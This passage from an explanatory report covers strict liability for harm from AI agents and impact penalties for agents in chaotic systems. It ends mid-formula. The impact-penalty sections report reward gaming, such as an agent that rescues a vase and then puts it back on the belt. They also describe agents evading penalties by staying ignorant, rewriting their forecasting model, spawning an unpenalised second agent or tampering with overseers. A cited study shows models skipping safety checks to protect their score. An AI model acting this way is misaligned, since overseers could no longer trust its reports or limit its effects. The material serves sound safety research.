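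## Liability for harm that nobody could foresee

Under strict liability, the fruit growers would no longer have to show that anyone was careless. They would still have to prove that releasing the beetles caused their loss, and many courts would also ask whether the rule exists to cover that kind of loss. Courts often decide this by asking whether the loss was foreseeable, so even strict liability may leave the growers without a remedy.

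### Reservoirs, solvent and frightened mink

The English rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found disused mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly, and in 1860 the water burst through into Thomas Fletcher's coal workings. Rylands himself had not been careless, but the House of Lords held him liable because people who put their land to an unusual use, by keeping something there that is likely to do damage if it escapes, do so at their own risk.

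In 1994, the House of Lords decided in *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* that strict liability under *Rylands v Fletcher* does not cover damage that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. This had been unclear for more than a century. Workers at a tannery had spilled small amounts of solvent over many years, and it seeped through the groundwater to a borehole 1.3 miles away that supplied drinking water. Nobody could reasonably have expected this at the time of the spills, so the water company had to pay for finding another source.

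American courts impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Strict liability covers only harm that results from that risk. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), a timber company's blasting frightened the mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their young. Washington State's highest court rejected the farmer's strict liability claim because blasting is unusually dangerous due to flying rock and shaking ground, not its effect on nervous animals.

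How the harm comes about matters less in America than in England. The second *Restatement* imposes strict liability even if an unexpected force of nature helped cause the harm. English law has an "act of God" exception. In 1876 it protected a landowner whose ornamental lakes burst in an extraordinary rainstorm, although later judges have read it narrowly. A freak wind might excuse the agricultural agency in England but not in America.

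The growers would face other difficulties in both countries. *Rylands* covers things that escape, but the agency released its beetles on purpose, with official approval. An American court would have to find that releasing an approved insect is abnormally dangerous. The importer and the care home families would have even less chance, since selling wheat futures is common and nobody considers closing a school a significant physical danger.

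### How strict liability affects the amount of risky activity

The economist Steven Shavell set out the main economic argument for strict liability in 1980:

1. A person who creates a risk chooses both how carefully to act and how often to act.
2. Under negligence, someone who takes reasonable care pays nothing if harm follows. The threat of damages is therefore a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.
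3. Some risk remains after those precautions. The victims bear it, so the careful person has no financial reason to consider it when deciding how often to act.
4. Under strict liability, the person pays for all the harm. The same precautions are still worth taking, but each additional act now carries an expected bill for the harm that care cannot prevent.
5. The person therefore acts only when the benefit exceeds the cost of care plus the remaining expected harm.

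A court could in principle find someone negligent for acting too often, but it would need to know how much each act was worth, and courts rarely try to determine that.

Suppose a pest-control firm deploys the beetle agent for profit. As in the earlier example, a $20,000 survey cuts the chance of a $2 million crop loss from 3% to 1%. The season's first release is worth $90,000, and each later one is worth $20,000 less than the one before. Under negligence, the firm pays for surveys, because skipping one would expose it to $60,000 in expected damages. It makes four releases, because a fifth would be worth less than its survey. Under strict liability, each surveyed release costs the firm $40,000 ($20,000 for the survey and $20,000 in expected damages), so it stops after three. The fourth would have been worth $30,000 but cost the firm and the growers a combined $40,000.

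The result is much worse if the firm owns only $500,000, since it cannot lose more than that. A survey then reduces its expected payment from $15,000 to $5,000, which does not justify spending $20,000. The firm skips the surveys and makes four releases. (The table ignores the small chance of two crop losses in one season.)

| Rule and firm | Surveys? | Releases | Expected crop loss | Net benefit to everyone |
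|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, firm can pay | Yes | 4 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Strict liability, firm can pay | Yes | 3 | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Strict liability, firm has $500,000 | No | 4 | $240,000 | $0 |

Shavell called firms that can't pay for all the harm they cause "judgment proof". In the example, strict liability leads a firm to pay for the survey only if it owns more than $1 million. Under negligence, about $667,000 is enough, because a firm that does the survey isn't liable. Poorer firms can therefore take less care under strict liability than under negligence. A rich company could put itself in the same position by running its agent through a subsidiary with little money.

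### Deterrence when nobody knows what to prevent

Liability has no effect on precautions against a harm that nobody has imagined. The firm could decide whether a survey was worthwhile only because it knew what the survey was for. If the beetles carry a fungus that nobody has discovered, the threat of damages, however large, will not make anyone test for it.

Liability for harm that nobody could foresee may still affect how many releases a firm makes. Records of past releases might show that unpleasant surprises have cost $15,000 per release on average. If the firm has to pay for these too, its cost per release rises from $40,000 to $55,000, and it makes two releases instead of three. The firm needs to know only the average to make this decision, but a new kind of agent has no such record, so the firm has to guess. It may stop useful work if its guess is high, and it won't change its plans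 if its guess is low.

Liability can also encourage research into unknown risks. Suppose a $30,000 study has a 5% chance of revealing a hidden danger that would otherwise do $1 million of damage, and the firm could then avoid that damage at no cost. The study prevents $50,000 of damage on average, so a firm that had to pay for unforeseeable harm would commission it. Under negligence, the firm might prefer not to know, because discovering a danger makes it foreseeable. A court could treat skipping the study as careless, but it would have to judge years later which studies had seemed worth doing at the time. The foreseeability limit in *Cambridge Water* weakens this incentive even under strict liability, since a tannery has less reason to find out where its solvent goes if no other tannery is looking either.

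Neither effect helps much with the wheat sale. If selling changes only which importers fail, selling less often would not reduce the number of failures, and there would be no danger for researchers to find and remove. Making the pension fund pay every importer that would otherwise have survived would discourage the fund from trading without making bankruptcy rarer.

### Whether the developer or the deployer should pay

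*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes a common argument for making the company that provides an agent strictly liable. Users may be unable to recognise a defect or change how the agent works, so the provider can avoid accidents more cheaply than they can. But providers cannot anticipate what every user will do with an agent, and they fear risks they cannot quantify. Gabison and Xian suggest that the law should first settle who is liable, and the companies can then divide the cost by contract.

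The argument for provider liability is stronger when the agent is unpredictable than when the world it acts in is unpredictable. In the beetle case, the deployer decides how many beetles to release and where, so it has more control over the risk than the developer does. The developer has more control over risks that arise because thousands of copies of an agent act alike.

In *AI and Liability*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent as it would treat a human working for the deployer, because excusing companies for their AI's mistakes would reward them for replacing people with AI. This is a good reason not to give AI a special exemption, but it does not help the growers. An employer can be liable without being at fault itself, but only if an employee did something wrong, and there was nothing wrong with the choice of valleys.

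### The EU directive on defective products

From 9 December 2026, European Union law will treat software as a product whose manufacturer can be liable even if it was not careless. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the product liability directive of 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service from that date. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction made the start date one day earlier than in the original text. Products already on the market stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them.

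The new definition of a product includes software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the directive's introductory recitals treat an AI system's developer as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity. A deployer such as the agricultural agency counts as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the agent outside the developer's control.

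The victim must prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the victim shows that whatever is presumed is likely. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Sweden and Finland have dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, which may make the presumptions easier to use.

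Under the development risk defence, a developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. Interpreting the 1985 version of the directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the relevant time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew or what was usual in its industry. Under the new directive, the relevant time includes any period when the product remained under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that keeps updating an agent cannot rely only on what people knew when the agent launched.

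Article 18 lets countries keep existing restrictions on the defence and, under certain conditions, add new ones for particular product types. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany excludes it for genetically engineered products. In Finland, a developer will therefore have to pay for harm from a defect that no scientist could have found.

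The directive covers only certain losses, and only people can claim, not companies:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally.

The importer is a company and lost only money, so it could not claim. The growers might be individuals, but they could not claim for commercial orchards, which are professional property. The directive covers deaths like those in the care home, but the families would have to show that the agent was defective. The agent closed the schools on evidence that experts found convincing, and it was as safe as anyone could expect. The development risk defence would not arise, because there was no defect to discover. An agent with no defect that does harm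 in a chaotic system may therefore fall outside the directive everywhere in the EU, including Finland.

Each country must write the directive into its own law by 9 December. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts and seven at an early stage. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the older national law.

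### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil's proposals for American law go beyond relaxing the foreseeability test. Weil would treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable for the resulting harm. Weil is mainly concerned with disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for. The threat of a lawsuit afterwards does too little to deter companies from risking them, for the same reason it failed to deter the firm with $500,000.

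Weil would have courts award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, after smaller failures that reveal a risk of a much larger one. Suppose that each year a type of agent has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million loss and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The possible disaster adds $10 million a year to the expected harm. If a court added $1 billion to the damages for each smaller failure, the developer would expect to pay that $10 million a year before a disaster left it unable to pay. American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, but Weil would drop this requirement.

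The calculation depends heavily on the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance were one in a million, the right addition would be $100 million instead of $1 billion. The approach also works only if precautions against the small failure would make the disaster less likely. That is plausible for an agent that breaks out of a test environment, but the importer's bankruptcy is not a sign of any larger danger that the pension fund could have reduced.

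### Insurance, funds and shared liability

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, which addresses the problem of firms too poor to pay. If the firm with $500,000 needs $2 million of cover for each release, an insurer will charge at least $60,000 without a survey and $20,000 with one. The firm then pays for surveys and makes three releases, as a richer firm would. This works only if the insurer can check that the surveys took place. American nuclear power has a similar system under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if one accident exhausts it, they all contribute to the remaining cost, up to a limit.

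A compensation fund can pay victims without a lawsuit over who was at fault. A tax on each dose funds the US vaccine injury programme, which has a table of injuries and the time within which each must appear. People whose injuries fit the table do not have to prove that the vaccine caused them. A fund for released insects could cover crop losses in any district where the species had recently established itself. Such a table would be much harder to write for wheat sales, because almost any bankruptcy anywhere could be a downstream effect of a sale.

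Liability could instead be proportional to the risk a defendant created. With an attributable fraction of about 17%, as in the earlier wheat example, the pension fund would pay about 17% of the losses of every importer that failed. Its total payment would equal the losses from the 200 bankruptcies that the sale added. Under the more-likely-than-not standard, the fund would pay nothing.

Courts already divide liability without proof of individual causation in a few special situations. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the claimant had developed cancer because of a drug her mother took during pregnancy, and nobody could tell which company had made the pills. California's highest court allowed her to recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. Proportional liability for AI agents would need good evidence about rates of harm, collected before and after deployment.

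A government could instead charge for the risk when the agent acts, whether or not harm follows. A levy of $20,000 per surveyed release and $60,000 per unsurveyed one would give even a poor firm the right incentives, because it would have to pay before any crop failed. The money could go into a compensation fund. Nobody would have to trace a particular loss to a particular release, but a regulator would have to estimate the average harm.

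### Proposals before the US Congress

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI is safest when "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But there are few precedents for deciding who pays when an agent goes wrong, or how careful its developer must be (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gap.

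Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to apply product liability law to AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* lists defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products as grounds for a claim. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* explains that deployers could be liable for misusing or modifying a system without permission, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. The bill would make developers liable when a failure to take reasonable care is "a proximate cause" of harm, according to the text quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Foreseeability would still matter in the usual way for such claims.

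Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy put forward the AI Agent Accountability Act around the start of October 2026, after AI agents had broken into several organisations' computers. The existing federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no human told the agent to hack anything. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. This standard is close to negligence and covers only hacking.

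There is growing evidence that a developer should have known what its agent could do. In Johnson (2026), *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, the lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues that only the first company whose agent carried out such a hack could say it had not known the agent was capable of it. Past cases are less informative about a chaotic system, because the next importer to fail will probably fail through a different chain of events. Earlier bankruptcies show at most how often importers fail.

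Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, from the same month, is closest to strict liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as making it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Unless a statute clearly provides otherwise, courts may still limit strict liability to the kinds of harm that made the activity dangerous, as they did in the mink case.

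At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm recommended a narrower form of strict liability. It would apply to developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident leads to serious physical injury or death, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Other senators have considered a duty of care. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that under a draft bill, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The bill would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If the override extended to state liability law, it could prevent states from adopting strict liability themselves.

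Of these proposals, perhaps only the CLAIM Act would clearly help the victims in the three original cases. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Innovation, insurability and fairness

Opponents say that more liability would slow American AI. *Reason* argues that Hawley's bills would set back both AI and the wider economy. At the September hearing, Republican senators repeatedly warned against falling behind China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Strict liability is partly meant to reduce the scale of risky activities, so discouraging some deployments is not in itself an objection. It becomes one when a company pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. If a beetle release is worth $90,000 to farmers but the firm's fee is only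 $35,000, expected costs of $40,000 will stop the release, even though it would have produced a net benefit of $50,000. The firm could charge more, but farmers who expect to benefit from their neighbours' releases may refuse to pay.

Insurers' ability to cover the risk could depend more on knowing how often losses occur, and whether they occur together, than on predicting individual losses. Insurers already cover damage from storms and hail that nobody can forecast a year ahead. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing a $2 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $200 million a year and will rarely pay more than $260 million. If all the agents run on one model and fail together, the average is the same, but each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $20 billion. Harm that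 spreads through a chaotic system from independent acts may therefore be easier to insure than harm from a shared defect, provided somebody can measure how much the agents add to the usual rate of losses.

Somebody has to bear the growers' loss, though neither they nor the agency did anything wrong. Making the agency pay can seem unfair, but so can leaving the loss with the growers. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that strict liability is fair when a person exposes others to a risk much greater than the risks they impose in return. The agency exposed the growers to an introduced insect, and the growers imposed no comparable risk on the agency. The pension fund and the importer both traded in a market where every order changes who later prospers and who fails. Under Fletcher's argument, the importer therefore has no claim unless the fund's trading made bankruptcy more common.

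Fairness also depends on whether companies could have known the rules when they acted. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm or the conduct came earlier. A developer might then have to pay for harm caused by an agent that it had priced and insured under different rules. Higher liability cannot change how many agents the developer deployed before the law existed, but it can give the developer a reason to withdraw or correct those still running.

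## Penalising an agent's impact in a chaotic world

Liability affects an AI agent only through the companies that build and run it. A developer can also discourage side effects by adding an impact penalty to the agent's own objective, which subtracts reward when the agent changes the world. The developer then doesn't have to list every possible harm in advance. Much of the research on this idea goes back to *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), in which Armstrong and Levinstein worried that a powerful agent told to filter spam might shut down the internet. With a penalty for large changes, the agent would filter the messages without shutting down the internet.

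In a chaotic system, even a small act eventually changes almost everything, so a simple penalty on impact is much the same for careful and reckless acts.

### The general form

Most proposals share a form set out by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*:

reward = task reward − λ × d(s, b)

Here s is the state of the world after the agent acts, b is the baseline state, and d measures how far apart they are. The developer chooses the weight λ, which sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of d. This λ is unrelated to the Lyapunov exponent, which is also written λ.

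Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain how the penalty weight, λ, can separate intended effects from side effects. An agent crossing a room can save a little time by walking through a vase, while an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Suppose each breakage counts as one unit of change and λ is 5. If the shortcut is worth 1 point, taking it loses the agent 4 points overall, so it walks round the vase. If the omelette is worth 50 points, the agent still gains 45 after the penalty, so it breaks the eggs.

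### Two baselines

The baseline can be the world in which the agent never acted. For the pension fund, that would be October as it would have been if nobody had switched the agent on. Armstrong and Levinstein use this baseline, and suggest sending the agent's start-up signal through an unstable gas that very occasionally blocks it, so that the agent has a real chance of staying off.

The drawback is that this baseline includes the events the agent is supposed to prevent. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so some versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

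The other common baseline is the world in which the agent skips only its latest act. The agent is penalised for each change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by reversing it later. But a comparison made immediately after the act misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate both worlds forward with the agent idle and compare them at each step. A few steps are enough for the vase, but the beetle case would require simulating eight months of winds.

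Both baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. Lindner and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash.

### Two measures of deviation

The two best-known measures compare what the agent could still do from each state. Relative reachability starts from how easily an agent in state x can get to state y:

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps the journey takes, E is the expected value, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. The discount γ is at most 1, and a lower γ makes distant states count for less. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all n states x:

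d(s, b) = (1/n) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

For example, a world consisting only of two vases, each whole or broken, has four states. With γ equal to 1, R is 1 for any state the agent can still reach and 0 for the rest. The agent can reach all four states from the baseline, where both vases are whole. Breaking one vase makes two states unreachable, so d is 0.5. Breaking both makes three unreachable, so d is 0.75. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for breaking the first vase, so the agent has no reason to spare the second.

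Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed the other measure, attainable utility preservation. The developer picks n side goals, and Vᵢ(s) is the most reward the agent could earn from state s if it pursued goal i:

d(s, b) = (1/n) Σ |Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s)|

Suppose a trading agent could earn 10 on each of three side goals, and that cornering the wheat market would change these to 10, 16 and 7. The deviation is the average size of the changes, (0 + 6 + 3)/3, or 3. Because gains count as well as losses, the measure discourages an agent from accumulating power. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that the agent can get around this by building a second agent that the penalty does not cover and letting it gain the power instead.

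Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures in small grid worlds. With the baseline that skips the latest act, agents using either measure avoided the bad behaviour in all three worlds where the team tried the combination. But the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, and the researchers set the weight for each world by trying eight values and keeping the one that gave the best behaviour. The pension fund has no perfect model of the wheat market and cannot rerun October to compare eight weights.

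### Why chaos freezes the agent

Lindner and colleagues argue that both baselines fail in chaotic environments. Whatever the agent does, the later state will be completely different from the baseline, so every action gets a heavy penalty and the agent does nothing. If the developer lowers the penalty's weight until the agent acts, the penalty becomes too weak to prevent real harm.

Suppose the pension fund's agent can sell its wheat carefully, for a reward of 10, or recklessly, for a reward of 12. By October, either sale leads to a world that hardly resembles the baseline. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible difference, the world after the careful sale differs from the baseline by 0.90, and the world after the reckless sale by 0.95.

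| Weight λ | Careful sale | Reckless sale | No sale | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5 | 7.25 | 0 | Reckless sale |
| 12 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | Reckless sale |
| 13 | −1.7 | −0.35 | 0 | No sale |

No value of the weight λ makes the agent sell carefully. As λ rises, the agent switches straight from the reckless sale to no sale. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that a developer who starts with a very large weight and gradually reduces it could see a similar jump. The agent might do nothing through a million small reductions, then go straight to dangerous behaviour at the next one.

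Stopping the agent from acting doesn't protect anyone either, because importers also go bankrupt when it keeps the wheat. Keeping the wheat incurs no penalty only because it is the baseline.

The argument depends on how far ahead the penalty measures deviation. Two days after the sale, the careful version might deviate by 0.01 and the reckless one by 0.3, so many penalty weights would separate them. Measuring over such a short period would therefore let the wheat agent act, but it would not count the beetles' arrival in the orchards.

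Measures of ability may also be less vulnerable to chaos than direct comparisons of states. Different weather next spring would hardly change how much profit an agent could expect to make over ten years, though it may determine whether the agent can bring in a particular harvest. The vulnerability of attainable utility preservation would therefore depend largely on which side goals the developer chose.

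### Comparing odds over coarse variables

Armstrong and Levinstein had anticipated the problem and suggested a remedy with two parts. The developer describes the world with broad variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and ignores the positions of atoms. The agent then compares the probabilities of these variables' values with and without itself, so only changes it can predict in advance count. If X means that somebody switched the agent on, one version of the penalty is

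R = max |P(v | X) − P(v | not X)|

where v runs over every possible combination of values. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or even billions of variables, so that an agent could not take over the world without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the agent only estimates their probabilities.

Both parts are necessary. Lindner and colleagues note that broad variables can be chaotic too, since next month's weather in a region is as sensitive to small disturbances as the weather on one street. Probabilities help because averaging over the world's many other small disturbances makes the agent's own disturbance hard to notice. As of 2021, they knew of no working method based on this idea.

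The formula can make R almost zero even when an agent causes a disaster. Ten independent yes-or-no variables, each with even odds, have 1,024 equally likely combinations. An agent that takes control and fixes all ten raises one combination's probability from 1/1,024 to 1, so R is almost 1. But if the agent makes just one variable certain, and that variable is a famine, each combination that includes the famine rises only from 1/1,024 to 1/512, so R is about 0.001. Armstrong and Levinstein present the formula only as one measure that could work. Using the largest change in the probability of any single variable avoids this weakness, and the examples below use that version.

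### The breakfast and the election

Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate the remedy with an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. They think this should not count as a high impact, since all sorts of minor events could have swung such a close election.

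They give no figures, so suppose that without the AI the voter would have eaten biscuits, and that Alice's chance of winning is 50.0% with biscuits and 50.1% with apricots. The probability changes by 0.001. With a weight of 20, the penalty is 0.02, which is negligible if the voter's enjoyment of the apricots is worth 1.

Now suppose the AI knows the voter and the state of the race so well that it gives Alice a 2% chance with biscuits and a 99% chance with apricots. The change in probability is 0.97 and the penalty is 19.4, almost a thousand times as large as before. The breakfast and the election result are the same as in the earlier case, and only the AI's forecast differs.

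In the wheat case, the penalty depends on which variables the developer chooses. Suppose again that a sale raises each importer's chance of failure from 1.0% to 1.2%. The probability for any one importer changes by only 0.002. But if there are 100,000 importers and they fail independently, the chance that more than 1,100 fail rises from about 0.1% to 99.8%, and a penalty on the total is close to its maximum. If the sale changes only which importers fail, neither probability changes, so a penalty on the total, like the attributable fraction, ignores such acts.

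The total can also hide harm. A hundred copies of an agent might each raise the expected number of failures by only 2, far too few to stand out, but together raise it by 200. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. As an obvious precaution, the developer could calculate the penalty for all the copies together.

Choosing the variables also requires a judgement about what matters. Naiff and Goel repeat an example in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass moved, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison.

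### Better forecasters answer for more

Armstrong and Levinstein regard poor forecasting as helpful. An AI that has difficulty predicting an outcome will give it similar odds whether or not the AI is present, which keeps small accidental effects out of the penalty. With better forecasting, the agent is penalised for more of its effects. Lindner and colleagues expect the pressure to do nothing to increase as agents become better at predicting their effects in detail. They advise against limiting an agent's foresight to prevent this, because an agent needs foresight to avoid side effects at all.

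Holding an agent responsible for more consequences is not obviously a fault. Someone who knows that the breakfast they serve will decide an election is choosing the winner, and by ordinary moral standards they are responsible for that choice. The AI in the example can also avoid the penalty easily, by serving the biscuits the voter would have eaten anyway. The penalty is a bigger problem when the agent foresees a large effect from every way of doing its job, because it will then not do the job.

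A more serious fault is that the penalty applies to good effects as well as bad ones. If the health ministry's agent foresaw that closing the schools would save thirty people in a care home, the penalty would be as large as if it had foreseen their deaths. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose AI loses reward for each kilogram of waste, so it may choose a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen. A developer can correct this by telling the agent which effects are bad, but the penalty was supposed to make a long list of bad effects unnecessary.

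Chaos limits how much an agent can be held responsible for. Past the intrinsic limit of predictability, even the best forecaster gives later events the same odds whether or not an ordinary sale takes place, so the penalty is zero. If the wheat market has a limit like the weather's, an agent planning in March will not become responsible for what happens to one importer in October, however good its models get.

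### The reward for not looking

If the penalty depends on what the agent predicts, the agent may do better by not investigating. In the breakfast example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the breakfast decides the election, made up of a 5.05% chance that apricots would make Alice win and a 4.95% chance that they would make Bob win. An AI that has not investigated sees only the difference, which is the same 0.1 percentage points as before.

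The AI could first ask the voter a few questions, without reducing its score, and learn which case it is in. In nine cases out of ten, it would find that the breakfast doesn't matter and serve apricots for a gain of 1. In the tenth, it would face a penalty of 20 for serving apricots, so it would serve biscuits and gain nothing. Its average score is 0.90 if it asks and 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 if it doesn't, so it would give up as much as 0.08 to avoid hearing the answers.

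This happens because opposite effects cancel in the forecast of an agent that has not looked into them. If the breakfast could only help Alice, nothing would cancel, and the agent would benefit from looking. The incentive to stay ignorant therefore applies to effects that could go either way, which includes most remote effects in a chaotic system.

An agent could also alter the forecasting model. Armstrong and Levinstein worry about an AI that rewrites the part of itself that calculates the probabilities, or the part that prepares the data. Naiff and Goel point out that the agent has an incentive to make its own model register a low impact, whatever happens in the real world. They found very little research on the problem. Skipping a few questions is much easier than rewriting a model, and harder for a developer to notice.

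Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, tested whether four language models would inspect the available safety evidence before launching or cancelling systems in fields such as healthcare and fraud detection. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling scored 0.

In a set of 50 scenarios, all four models always looked when looking lost them no points and had no further consequences. When looking lost them 60 points, the rate fell to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3. Some of this drop is sensible, because if every undetected problem makes the launch fail, skipping the inspection scores better whenever the chance of a problem is below 40%. But the models do not seem to have calculated this. In the main experiment, raising the stated chance of a problem from 10% to 70% changed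 the rate of looking by at most 21 percentage points.

Another condition resembles an impact penalty more closely. Looking carried no penalty in itself, but whatever the model found would create a duty to fix it and might delay or cancel the launch. The rate of looking fell to 40% for o3 and 90% for Sonnet 4.6, and stayed at 100% for the other two models. With the duty but no threat of cancellation, o3 looked 86% of the time. So one of the four models often avoided knowledge that could lose it points, mostly because of the points rather than the duty. Tafveez did not train any of the models with an impact penalty. Such training might strengthen the avoidance, since an agent that skipped the questions would collect more reward.

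### Charging for what the agent has not checked

A developer can remove the reward for ignorance by changing the order of the calculation. The penalty above averages the possible effects and then takes the size of the result. If it instead takes the size of each possible effect and then averages those sizes, opposite effects no longer cancel. An AI that has not asked the voter anything has a 10% chance of deciding the election, so its penalty is 20 × 0.10, or 2.

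| What the penalty measures | Best result without looking | Average result after looking |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the average effect | 0.98, serving apricots | 0.90 |
| Average size of the effect | 0, serving biscuits | 0.90 |

Under the second penalty, the agent does better if it looks, but the penalty can also make it freeze again. In a fully chaotic market, any act in March ruins about 1,000 of the 100,000 importers and saves about 1,000 others. If each of these changes counts, the agent incurs as large a penalty for the careful sale as for any other act.

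Comparing total failures helps here too. If about 1,000 importers fail in each of two worlds, but mostly different ones, the totals typically differ by about 36. If the reckless sale raises the expected number of failures to 1,200, its total differs from the baseline's by about 200. With a weight of 0.1 per importer, the careful sale is worth 10 − 3.6, or 6.4, and the reckless one 12 − 20, or −8. The agent now sells carefully, which no weight in the earlier table could make it do. This works because many separate outcomes average out, so it doesn't help with a single election or care home.

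An average can hide a rare disaster, so a developer might also penalise any increase in the chance of extreme outcomes. Suppose a trade slightly reduces ordinary failures but adds a 1% chance that 5,000 importers fail together. The expected number of failures could stay at about 1,000, while the chance of more than 2,000 rises from almost nothing to 1%. The penalty would apply to this trade but not to the careful sale that only changes who fails.

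A tail penalty also gives an honest agent a reason to investigate. An agent that knows little about a beetle cannot rule out a crop failure, and a survey could narrow the range of possible outcomes. But an agent that has never considered hoverflies will forecast no danger from them. To account for dangers the agent has not considered, the developer could set default odds from records of similar acts, such as a 3% chance of a crop loss for an unsurveyed release and 1% for a surveyed one. This resembles the levy on releases described earlier, except that the agent loses reward instead of the firm paying money. Because the default odds depend on records, they would work better for beetle releases than for a new kind of trading.

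### Outside forecasters

Another reply is to have someone other than the agent forecast whether the breakfast matters, so that the agent gains nothing by not asking. But the agent might then interfere with the forecaster. Armstrong and Levinstein warn against defining the probabilities as the output of a particular box, because an agent can modify the box.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, built a system for language-model agents along these lines, adapting attainable utility preservation. They replaced the side goals with scores from separate overseers. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure and rated the available moves. Five overseers running on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the moves for concerns such as harm and honesty. The penalty for a move was the total difference between its scores and those of the safest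 move available, which served as the baseline. After each move, the system adjusted the weight:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

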